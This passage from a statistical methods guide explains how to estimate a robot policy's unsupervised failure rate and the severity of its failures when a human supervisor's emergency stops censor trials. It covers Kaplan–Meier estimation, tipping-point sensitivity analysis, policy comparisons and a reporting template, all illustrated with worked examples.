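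A lab can use such pairs to correct its own simulator. Suppose it simulates the rest of each of its 25 stopped trials and six fail, so *q* is 0.24 and θ is 21%. If its simulator had Hickok's error rates, about 5.4 of the six simulated failures and 8.6 of the 19 simulated successes would have failed in reality. With those 14 failures, *q* is 0.56 and θ is 29%. Hickok's rates depend on the policies, objects and tasks tested, so each lab needs its own pairs. The best pairs come from physically replaying trials that the lab's supervisor stopped.

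## Estimate severity when a stop softens the failure

The methods so far count every failure equally, whether the arm brushes the mannequin or hits it at full speed. A company that plans to withdraw its supervisor also needs to know how bad the failures would be. Stops make this hard to measure because they prevent the harm when they are timely and reduce it when they are late.

From the same log, a lab can therefore overestimate how often its robot fails and underestimate the harm. Suppose 10 of the 25 stopped trials in the running example would have failed, so θ is 25%. A lab that counts every stop as a failure reports 40%. Yet the recorded harm omits the ten failures that the supervisor prevented and understates any that the supervisor softened. If the lab divides the recorded harm by 40 "failures", the average failure looks even milder, because 25 of the 40 did no harm.

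The prevented failures may also have been worse than the ones that happened, as Waymo's simulated contacts tended to be.

It helps to estimate frequency and severity separately. *Failing Gracefully*, which simulates accidents with household robots, multiplies the probability that a failure harms something by a score for how severe the harm would be. For two of four routes along which an arm carried an object over a table, the predicted harm was close to the harm in simulation. For the other two it was roughly a tenth of it. The paper suggests that the probability model needs refining, a diagnosis that a single combined score would have made harder. (With only about 15 simulated drops per route, chance may have contributed too.)

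### What a tenth of a second of braking does

Suppose the arm is moving toward the mannequin at 1.0 metre per second and the emergency stop slows it by 5 metres per second squared. If braking begins 0.1 second before contact, the arm touches the mannequin at

*v* = *v*₀ − *at* = 1.0 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 m/s

The log records a contact at 0.5 m/s. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the contact has a quarter of the energy it would have had at 1.0 m/s.

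The arm travels 7.5 centimetres during that tenth of a second, and it would need ten centimetres to stop. Each centimetre of braking removes a tenth of the original energy. If the brake engages ten centimetres from the mannequin, the log contains no failure. If it engages one centimetre away, the log records a contact at 0.95 m/s. The policy behaves identically in all these cases, and a difference of less than 0.2 second in the supervisor's reaction time determines whether the arm stops in time or hits the mannequin hard.

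Energy may understate the difference in injury. *In search of the severity dimension of traffic events* (Laureshyn, De Ceunynck and colleagues, 2017) cites a rule of thumb that the share of two-car collisions that kill someone rises with the fourth power of the change in speed on impact. Halving that change would cut the share to a sixteenth. The rule is for cars and shouldn't be used for robot arms, but it shows that a modest reduction in speed can hide much of the harm a failure would otherwise have caused.

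Some late stops hardly soften the impact. The operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit and killed a pedestrian at 39 miles per hour, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. The robot arm would slow by only 0.1 m/s in 0.02 seconds of braking. The log should therefore also show when the brake took effect.

### Censor the speed instead of the time

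Suppose that five of the 15 failures in the running example were contacts with the mannequin and the other ten were dropped objects. The contact speeds, in metres per second, were 0.2, 0.3+, 0.4, 0.5+ and 0.6, where + marks a stop already under way. (Those two trials are among the 15 failures, not the 25 stopped trials.)

At face value, one contact in five, or 20%, was faster than 0.5 m/s. But the two softened speeds are right-censored, since without the stop the arm would have hit the mannequin faster than the log shows. An analyst can apply Kaplan–Meier with speed in place of time:

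| Speed (m/s) | Contacts at this speed or above | Unsoftened contacts at this speed | Estimated share above this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The estimated share of contacts above 0.5 m/s is 53%. The contact at 0.6 m/s now counts as 2.67 contacts because it receives all the weight of the contact at 0.5+ and part of the weight of the contact at 0.3+.

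Medical researchers similarly treat blood pressure as censored when a patient takes drugs that lower it. *Prospective association between depressive symptoms and blood-pressure related outcomes in Kosovo* states the assumption that, without treatment, the patient's pressure would have been at least as high as the measured value. For a robot, the assumption is that the arm would have hit at least as fast without the stop. This is usually reasonable, but it fails if the policy was about to slow the arm anyway or if the emergency stop jerked the arm forward.

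### Supervisors brake hardest in the worst cases

Five contacts are too few to make the 53% estimate reliable. It would rise to 80% if the contact at 0.4 m/s had also been softened, and fall to 40% if the one at 0.3 m/s had not been. The estimate also assigns zero probability to would-be speeds above 0.6 m/s, because no unsoftened contact was faster. But the contact recorded as 0.5+ could have come from the arm in the braking example, which would have struck at 1.0 m/s.

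More contacts would reduce the sampling error, but Kaplan–Meier would still assume that a contact softened to 0.3 m/s would otherwise have been typical of all contacts above 0.3 m/s. This assumption fails if supervisors brake earliest and hardest when the arm is moving dangerously fast, because the contacts that would have been most severe then appear in the log at low speeds.

The assumption can fail even if the supervisor stops the arm at random. Lin (2000) explains why for medical costs. Patients who run up costs quickly tend to have high costs both when they leave a study and at the end of treatment, so their cost on leaving is informative even if they leave at random. According to Chen, Bang and Hoch (2024), in *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, the same is true of quality-of-life measures, and standard survival methods are not valid on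 either scale. Similarly, an arm that was moving fast before braking is still relatively fast a tenth of a second later.

The error can go in either direction. Suppose four contacts would have happened at 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 m/s, so half would have been faster than 0.5 m/s.

| What the supervisor does | Recorded speeds (m/s) | Raw share above 0.5 | Kaplan–Meier | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
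| Softens one slow and one fast contact by 0.3 m/s each | 0.1+, 0.4, 0.5+, 0.8 | 25% | 67% | 50% |
| Softens one fast contact by 0.7 m/s | 0.1+, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 | 25% | 33% | 50% |

In the top row, the softened slow contact drops out at 0.1 m/s, and some of its weight goes to the fast contacts. In the bottom row, the contact that drops out at that speed was a fast one, and most of its weight goes to slow contacts.

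### Reconstruct the speed from the log

A robot's controller usually measures how fast the arm was moving when the brake engaged, and a lab that logs this speed has little need for Kaplan–Meier. Suppose the log shows that the arm was moving at 1.0 m/s before the 0.5+ contact and at 0.4 m/s before the 0.3+ contact when the brake engaged. The five would-be speeds are then 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 m/s. Of these, 40% are above 0.5 m/s, which is less than the Kaplan–Meier estimate. But the average energy of a contact is 1.9 times the recorded average, mostly because of the 1.0 m/s contact.

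If the log has only the contact speed and the braking time, the lab can add *at* back to the speed. Yap, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Adjusting for Medication Use in GWAS*, compared corrections of this kind in a study of genes and blood pressure. Of their 407,960 participants, 93,450 took drugs to lower their blood pressure. One correction added 10 units to the reading of everyone on treatment, and another added a separate amount for each class of drug. A third predicted the untreated pressure from factors such as age and family history, and kept the measured value if the prediction was lower. All three generally showed stronger genetic effects than the raw readings.

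Leaving out the treated people reduced the study's statistical power. Leaving out the robot's two softened contacts would leave only three and discard the one that would have been worst. Nobody knows the participants' true untreated pressures, so the comparison can't show which correction was most accurate. The amounts added for each drug were averages from earlier trials, whereas a robot lab can measure the braking in each contact.

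Reconstruction still requires assuming what the arm would have done without the stop, and such assumptions can change the estimate considerably. Laureshyn and colleagues filmed a junction in Minsk for three days and found 1,165 cases where a vehicle turned left in front of an oncoming one. For each, they used the formula above to calculate how severe a collision would have been if both drivers had braked for the time available. With no braking, every case had a severity above zero. With normal braking (4 m/s²), 564 did, and with emergency braking (8 m/s²), 104 did.

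The ranking also changed. The case that ranked first under emergency braking ranked 409th with no braking. Its impact would have been only moderately hard, but the vehicles missed each other so narrowly that braking could barely have helped.

To estimate unsupervised severity, the analyst should leave out the supervisor's braking but keep any braking the policy would have done itself. Assuming constant speed is a reasonable default when the arm was a tenth of a second from contact, and much more reliable than predicting what a policy would do over the next four minutes. It is less reliable if a person is in the way, because pedestrians can stop in a fraction of a second or even jump back, as Laureshyn and colleagues point out.

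### Include the contacts that never happened

Reconstruction corrects the severity of the contacts in the log, but it doesn't account for contacts that timely stops prevented. To estimate the severity of all the contacts that would have happened without stops, the analyst has to model severity jointly with the chance of a stop.

In the reconstructed log, two contacts are fast (above 0.5 m/s) and three are slow. Suppose the supervisor prevents 75% of fast contacts and 50% of slow ones. Without the supervisor, there would have been eight fast contacts (2 / 0.25) and six slow ones (3 / 0.5), so 57% of the 14 would have been fast. If fast contacts give less warning, the supervisor might instead prevent 50% of them and 70% of the slow ones. There would then have been four fast contacts (2 / 0.5) and ten slow ones (3 / 0.3), so only 29% of the 14 would have been fast.

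Both versions imply nine prevented contacts and fit the log equally well. A fuller model would treat speed as continuous and include a parameter for how strongly speed is related to the chance of a stop. The log can't determine that parameter, for the same reason that the data couldn't determine δ in Tsiatis's example. The lab needs outside evidence, such as replays of the stopped trials with a speed sensor on the mannequin. It can also use a simulator to estimate the probability of each severity level in each stopped trial, as Roy-Singh and colleagues did for road conflicts.

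Without such evidence, the lab can report bounds. Of the five recorded contacts, the one at 0.6 was above 0.5 m/s, and the one at 0.3+ might have been without the stop. The one at 0.5+ would have been too, provided that the brake had already begun to slow the arm. On that condition, the share above 0.5 m/s is between 40% and 60%. This range includes the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 53% but not the raw figure of 20%. Because there are only five contacts, accounting for sampling error with Wilson intervals widens the range to between 12% and 88%.

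Bounds can also cover the prevented contacts if the lab counts only severe failures. *New Traffic Conflict Measure Based on a Potential Outcome Model* (2019) classifies drivers by whether they would crash with an evasive action and whether they would crash without one. For robots, the four combinations correspond to precautionary stops, timely stops, late stops and stops that cause a failure.

The outcome in that scheme can be a severe failure instead of a crash. If the lab defines a severe failure as a contact above 0.5 m/s, a stop that cuts the speed from 1.0 to 0.5 m/s is a timely stop, because it prevented a severe failure. In the running example, between 2 and 28 of the 100 trials would have ended in a severe failure without a supervisor. The upper bound assumes that the 0.3+ m/s contact and all 25 stopped trials would have been severe.

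### Extrapolate from near misses

A cautious lab may have near misses but no contacts to analyse. Road safety researchers often have the same difficulty, and some use extreme-value theory, which estimates the probability of rare events from the tail of a distribution. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* describes recent work of this kind with sensor data from automated vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

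*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) sets out a common version. For each near miss, the analyst takes the shortest time to collision, which would be zero in a crash. The analyst then reverses the sign, so that larger values are more dangerous, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the values above a threshold. The chance that a near miss beyond the threshold becomes a crash is

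P(crash) = (1 + γ*y*/σ)^(−1/γ)

where *y* is the distance from the threshold to zero, σ is the spread of the near misses and γ is the shape of the tail. (If the bracket is zero or negative, the chance is zero. If γ is zero, the formula becomes *e*^(−*y*/σ).)

The result depends heavily on γ. Suppose σ is 0.2 and a robot lab counts every approach within one second of contact as a near miss, so *y* is 1.

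| γ | Expected contacts per 1,000 near misses |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1 |
| 0 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 17 |

A few dozen near misses are rarely enough to distinguish between these values. In *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, Davis, Hourdos and Xiong describe an early application to car-following in which the fitted distributions gave crashes a probability of zero.

The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the observed near misses. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* says the only significant threat to the method's validity in automated driving is that its mathematical conditions may not hold. That threat can be serious. In *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud fitted an extreme-value distribution to 29 near misses in which a car almost ran into the one ahead.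 The distribution predicted between 0.07 and 0.09 crashes (a 95% interval), but 14 had occurred. Twelve of those crashes happened in stop-and-go traffic, while the near misses came from faster driving.

Jonasson and colleagues also show predictions of right-angle collisions at 12 road junctions. These look better, since some roughly matched four years of crash counts. One junction is missing from the chart because its prediction was 387 collisions and the scale ends at 50.

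Stops create a further problem because the shortest time to collision already reflects any evasive action. Suppose an arm is half a second from the mannequin when the supervisor stops it. The near miss enters the data at about half a second, although the arm might have gone on to make contact. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states the underlying assumption that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to unobserved levels. A supervisor who always acts at half a second violates this assumption, because near misses cluster around that value and hardly any come closer. The fitted tail may then end before it reaches contact.

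Even a good fit would estimate the supervised contact rate, because it would extrapolate to contacts that happen despite the supervisor. Davis and colleagues show how much the assumed evasive action matters. They used video to reconstruct five near misses on a Minnesota freeway and calculated the weakest braking that would have prevented each collision. In the closest case, the driver braked at 5.3 metres per second squared and needed 5.2. The researchers then used data from surprise braking tests to estimate the probability that a driver would have braked too weakly in each case. The probabilities add up to 0.142 expected crashes, compared with five crashes if none of the drivers had braked.

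To estimate θ, the analyst has to remove the supervisor's action, as in the no-braking case, while keeping whatever the policy would have done to avoid contact. The analyst still has to do this when treating interrupted near misses as censored. *A Simulation Comparison of Estimators of Conditional Extreme Value Index* (2017) covers extreme-value estimators that use inverse-probability-of-censoring weights, but these estimators are designed for random censoring, and supervisors do not stop robots at random.

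In *A bivariate extreme value model for estimating crash frequency by severity*, Arun, Haque and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to frequency and severity together and found that a joint model did better than separate ones. A robot lab could jointly model time to contact and arm speed, but a stop changes both measurements, so the most useful near misses for this model are those in which the supervisor did nothing.

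## Test the assumptions, compare policies and report the result

Suppose a customer will accept the robot only if θ is below 25%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 17.0% and the upper limit of its 95% interval is 24.9%, so the robot seems to pass by 0.1 percentage points. This result assumes that only about two of the 25 stopped trials would have failed. A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation under other assumptions to find the tipping point, where the decision changes.

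### Vary *q* first

The simplest analysis needs only the counts. It varies *q* from 0 to 1.

| Stopped trials that would have failed | *q* | θ | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 25 | 0 | 15% | 9.3% to 23.3% |
| 2 of 25 | 0.08 | 17% | 10.9% to 25.5% |
| 5 of 25 | 0.2 | 20% | 13.3% to 28.9% |
| 10 of 25 | 0.4 | 25% | 17.5% to 34.3% |
| 25 of 25 | 1 | 40% | 30.9% to 49.8% |

The estimate stays below 25% only if *q* is under 0.4, which means that at most nine of the 25 stopped trials would have failed. A stricter customer might want the whole interval below 25%. The robot then fails the test if just two of them would have failed. (The Kaplan–Meier interval for nearly the same estimate ends just under 25% because it uses a different formula. No decision should rest on a gap that small.)

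### Multiply the hazard after a stop

A second analysis accounts for the time each stopped trial had left. It assumes a stopped trial would have faced *k* times the hazard of the trials still running. When *k* is 1, censoring is independent. A *k* above 1 means supervisors tend to stop the more dangerous trials.

*Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* (Jackson, White and colleagues, 2014) develops this approach for medical trials, using multiple imputation. The data contain no information about *k*, so the analyst has to choose its values.

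For the running example, the calculation fits on one line. According to the Kaplan–Meier curve, a trial that is still running after minute 3 has a chance of 80/85 × 65/70, or 0.874, of getting to minute 10 without failing. After minute 6 the chance is 65/70, or 0.929. Multiplying a hazard by *k* raises these chances to the power *k*, so the expected number of failures among the stopped trials is

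10 × (1 − 0.874^*k*) + 10 × (1 − 0.929^*k*)

| *k* | Failures among the 10 stopped at minute 3 | Failures among the 10 stopped at minute 6 | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 17.0% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 18.7% |
| 5 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 23.0% |
| 6.8 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 25.0% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 27.6% |

The tipping point is a *k* of about 6.8. (Multiplying the 5.9% and 7.1% hazards directly would give 24% for a *k* of 5, but with a large enough *k* it would also give probabilities above 100%.)

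The formula adds no failures for the five trials stopped at minute 9. No trial failed after minute 8, so the estimated hazard for their last minute is zero, and multiplying it by *k* does not change it. As a result, θ never exceeds 35%, however large *k* becomes, although the true upper bound is 40%. Jackson and colleagues' procedure has the same property, since it carries a participant censored after the last observed failure to the end of the study without a failure.

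*Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (Oodally, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a parametric model instead, which can extend the hazard beyond the last observed failure. With the constant hazard of 15 failures in 810 minutes, a *k* of 5 gives 23.3%, the tipping point drops to about 6.4, and θ approaches 40% as *k* grows.

That still gives each of the five trials only about a 9% chance of failing when *k* is 5. If the supervisor stopped them because the arm was about to hit the mannequin, 9% is far too low. A lab should review these recordings individually or report the worst case, in which all five would have failed. The tipping point for the other 20 then falls to a *k* of about 2.8.

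### Justify the range

A tipping point is useful only if somebody can judge whether the assumptions beyond it are plausible. Oodally and colleagues recommend setting the rules for choosing the range in advance, because seeing the results could influence what seems plausible.

The best evidence for *q* comes from replays. Four failures in ten replays gave an interval from 0.12 to 0.74, which spans 0.4, so ten replays are too few to show whether the robot meets the requirement.

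Reason codes can narrow the range further. Suppose the coder judged 10 of the 25 stops precautionary and 15 reactive. If 0% to 20% of the precautionary stops prevented a failure, the tipping point for the reactive ones is between 53% and 67%. This range is easier to discuss with a supervisor than an overall *q* of 0.4. Jackson and colleagues similarly allow a different multiplier for each reason for censoring, and leave it at 1 for participants who reach the end of the study.

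A lab can estimate *k* from comparable trials that continued. In the weighting example, judging by the near trials that continued, 11 of the stopped trials would have failed. That number requires a *k* of about 8, which is beyond the tipping point.

Known risk factors help show how large an assumed hazard multiplier is. Jackson and colleagues analysed 821 women in an HIV-prevention trial in Tanzania and found that those who had 10 to 29 alcoholic drinks a week had about 3.5 times the infection hazard of those who had none. A multiplier of 5 for women who left the study would therefore be larger than the one for heavy drinking. Similarly, if a robot's hazard triples when it carries a heavy object, its lab can ask whether a supervisor's decision to stop indicates an even larger increase.

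The cancer trial CodeBreaK 200 shows how much depends on this judgement. It compared the lung cancer drug sotorasib with chemotherapy, and 13% of the chemotherapy group never received their assigned treatment. Most of those patients soon withdrew. Oodally and colleagues found that sotorasib's advantage would lose statistical significance if the early dropouts from the chemotherapy group had a hazard 55% lower than the patients who stayed. The dropouts would then have done better than patients on sotorasib, which Oodally and colleagues consider improbable. Yet they also judge that the resulting survival curve isn't overly optimistic and may support the US drug regulator's doubts about the trial.

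In the other trial, ExteNET, the breast cancer drug neratinib would lose its significant advantage if early dropouts had 2.2 times the hazard of the other neratinib patients. Oodally and colleagues call this highly improbable because it would give the dropouts about three times the hazard of the placebo group. They divided 2.2 by 0.72, the ratio of the neratinib hazard to the placebo hazard, but they should have multiplied, which gives about 1.6 times. That is much more plausible for people who left a trial early.

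### The same trials can favour either policy

Stops can also change which of two policies looks better. Suppose we compare policy A, from the running example, with policy B, which had 22 failures and five stops in its own 100 trials.

| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Lower failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops count as successes | 15% | 22% | A |
| Stopped trials dropped | 20% | 23% | A |
| Stops count as failures | 40% | 27% | B |

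If *q* is the same for both policies, A's failure rate is 15% + 25% × *q* and B's is 22% + 5% × *q*. Both rates are 23.75% when *q* is 0.35. A has the lower failure rate when *q* is below 0.35, and B does when it is above.

Neither lead is secure, even under the rule that produces it. The difference between 15 and 22 failures could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.20), and the difference between 40 and 27 is borderline (*p* ≈ 0.05).

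There is no strong reason to assume that *q* is the same for both policies. Policy A may make fast, jerky movements that alarm the supervisor but seldom end badly. Policy B may move so smoothly that the supervisor steps in only when a cup is already slipping. The next table shows A's failure rate minus B's, so a negative number favours A.

| | *q* for B = 0 | *q* for B = 0.5 | *q* for B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
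| *q* for A = 0 | −7 points | −9.5 | −12 |
| *q* for A = 0.2 | −2 | −4.5 | −7 |
| *q* for A = 0.4 | +3 | +0.5 | −2 |
| *q* for A = 0.6 | +8 | +5.5 | +3 |
| *q* for A = 1 | +18 | +15.5 | +13 |

A is better whenever its *q* is below 0.28 + 0.2 × B's *q*. Whatever B's *q* is, A is better if its own *q* is below 0.28, and B is better if A's *q* is above 0.48. A lab with time for only a few replays should therefore spend most of them on A.

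In *Enhanced Tipping-Point Displays*, Liublinska and Rubin propose graphs of this kind for studies that compare two treatments. According to *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease*, the sensitivity analyses for the evoke and evoke+ drug trials included two-way tipping-point analyses, which look for combinations of assumptions that would change the conclusion.

Equal stop rates and an equal *k* don't guarantee a fair comparison either. In simulations by Jackson and colleagues, every group had the same rate of censoring, and censoring multiplied everyone's hazard by about 20. The standard analysis estimated a hazard ratio of about three between two groups, when the true ratio was about two. Because the hazard after censoring was so high, many people in both groups failed, which narrowed the real gap between them. Imputation with the correct multiplier removed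 the bias, but nobody knows that multiplier outside a simulation.

### What blinding and interleaving fix

Interleaving the policies protects a comparison from changes in the lab, which can affect the results more than the choice of policy does. Arkhangelskiy found that moving a camera and a bin to the other side of the robot shifted one policy's completion rate by 22 percentage points, more than the gap between the two best policies.

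*The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) describes a careful way to combine interleaving with blinding. The experimenters set up one starting layout, ran every policy from it in random order, then moved on to the next. The paper states that this eliminates operator bias.

That claim is too strong for trials that a supervisor can stop. Blinding removes bias from knowing which policy is running, but the supervisor still sees how the robot moves. Arkhangelskiy's operator was blinded too, and the share of runs with a safety stop still ranged from 2.0% to 18.6%.

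Those differences may be appropriate, since a dangerous policy should be stopped more often. But *q* can differ even when the supervisor applies the same rule to both policies. Suppose the rule is to stop the arm whenever it moves quickly within 20 centimetres of the mannequin. Policy A always moves quickly there and nearly always turns away in time. Policy B moves quickly there only when it has lost track of the mannequin. A's *q* might then be 0.1 and B's 0.8.

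Interleaving can also let one policy affect another's record. A supervisor who has just seen A nearly strike the mannequin may stop the next trial sooner, whichever policy is running. Random order spreads these extra stops across both policies but doesn't show how many were needless.

Ankile and colleagues compare policies in pairs, running both from the same starting position. They use McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where one policy succeeded and the other failed, and tests whether those pairs split evenly between the two policies. Pairing removes much of the noise caused by some positions being harder than others. If the supervisor stops one of the two trials, the pair has no result until the lab decides how to count the stop, so the test result depends on the counting rule.

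### Choose a test that matches the question

Two standard tests compare failure times between policies when stops are a competing risk. The log-rank test compares cause-specific hazards. At each failure time, it calculates how many of the failures each policy would have had if both had the same hazard, then adds up the differences from the actual numbers. Gray's test compares cumulative incidence.

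According to *Statistical methods to derive efficacy estimates of anti-malarials*, the log-rank test is suited to studying how a treatment affects the failure process, and Gray's test is suited to finding out which group is more likely to have failed by the end of the study.

In the competing-risks example, the two supervisors had identical failure hazards, so the log-rank statistic is exactly zero. But with 10,000 trials each, Gray's test would easily detect that 15% of trials failed under one supervisor and 13% under the other.

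Suppose policy B failed seven times at minute 2, eight at minute 5 and seven at minute 8, and the supervisor stopped it five times at minute 6. At minute 8, 70 of policy A's trials and 80 of B's were still running. If the hazards were the same, we would expect A to have 17.8 of the 37 failures. It had 15. The log-rank test gives a *p* of about 0.34, and Gray's test gives about 0.20. A looks slightly better on Gray's test because the supervisor removed more of A's trials before they could fail.

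The log-rank test and Gray's test agree when the competing event is equally common in both groups. Tai, Wee and Machin (2011), in *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints*, reanalysed a trial of 221 patients with cancer of the nose and throat. The cancer spread to distant organs in 38 patients who had radiotherapy alone and 18 who also had chemotherapy. Local recurrence, the competing event, occurred in 10 and 9 patients respectively. The log-rank test gave a *p* of 0.002 and Gray's test 0.003. Dignam and Kocherginsky found that in other trials the two tests can differ considerably for the same kind of event.

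The log-rank test compares θ only if censoring is independent for both policies. Gray's test compares supervised failure rates, not θ. A difference in failures may come from a difference in stops, so a lab should test and report both kinds of event, as *Methods of competing risks analysis of end-stage renal disease and mortality* recommends for medical studies. To compare θ, the lab should use the two-way table and say which cells are plausible.

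A lab that compares many policies also has to correct for the number of comparisons. Arkhangelskiy had four policies, which make six pairs, and multiplied each *p* value by six (the Bonferroni correction).

### A reporting template

Robot studies often report much less than a reader needs. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers on robot policies and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and that none gave confidence intervals or paired tests. The half-page template below is filled in for policy A, using the invented reason codes from above.

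| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | θ: the share of ten-minute trials, with objects placed as in these 100, in which the policy would drop an object or strike the mannequin if nobody could intervene |
| Trials | 100 started, none excluded: 60 finished, 15 failed, 25 stopped before any failure |
| Kinds of stop | 10 judged precautionary, 15 reactive; no automatic, administrative or accidental stops. Two late stops count among the failures |
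| Times of stops | 10 at minute 3, 10 at minute 6, 5 at minute 9 |
| Robot time | 810 minutes under the policy's control; stops cancelled another 115 |
| Supervised failure rate | 15% (95% interval 9.3% to 23.3%) |
| Bounds on θ | 15% to 40%; about 9% to 50% with sampling error |
| Main estimate of θ | 25% (about 15% to 35%), from random replays of ten stopped trials, of which four failed |
| Tipping point | θ is below 25% only if *q* is under 0.4, or *k* under about 6.4 with a constant hazard |
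| Severity | Ten dropped objects; five contacts at 0.2, 0.3+, 0.4, 0.5+ and 0.6 m/s, where + marks a late stop. The arm was moving at 0.4 and 1.0 m/s when those two stops took effect |

The lab has not shown that the robot meets the customer's requirement, because the main estimate is at the limit and its interval extends ten points to either side.

Failure needs a fuller definition than fits in a table cell. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, pause, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two of them called the trial a failure and the third called it a success. They recommend that the person who designs the task write detailed criteria in advance, and that somebody else score the trials.

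They also recommend recording each stage of a task. One of their policies served a pancake in only 4 of 23 trials, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23. For stopped trials, a record of the stages completed would show whether the supervisor tends to step in at a particular movement.

Publishing the trials lets readers apply a different counting rule. Ankile and colleagues released video and outcomes for 2,550 evaluation trials, along with the starting positions for each session. A reader who disagrees with how they counted an early stop can watch the video and recalculate the results.

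### Signs of a misleading report

Most of these signs are visible without access to the raw data.

- The denominator is too small. A lab that ran 100 trials and reports 15 failures in 75 has dropped the stopped ones. Rerunning every stopped trial until it ends by itself has much the same effect and is harder to spot, because the report will then show a full 100 trials.
- The counting rule appears only alongside the results. The developer of policy A could truthfully report 15% against 22%, and the developer of policy B 27% against 40%. The choice of summary figure allows the same freedom. On Arkhangelskiy's data, four reasonable measures produced three different winners.
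- The report gives a "failure rate" but doesn't say whether a supervisor was present.
- A survival analysis censors the stops without explaining why the stopped trials should have resembled those that continued.
- The sensitivity analysis ends just before the tipping point. If the lab had tried values of *k* only up to 5, every estimate of θ would have been below 25%.
- The comparison uses one value of *q* for both policies, although the supervisor stopped one of them five times as often.
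- The average severity includes late stops at their recorded speed, or counts needless stops as failures that did no harm.
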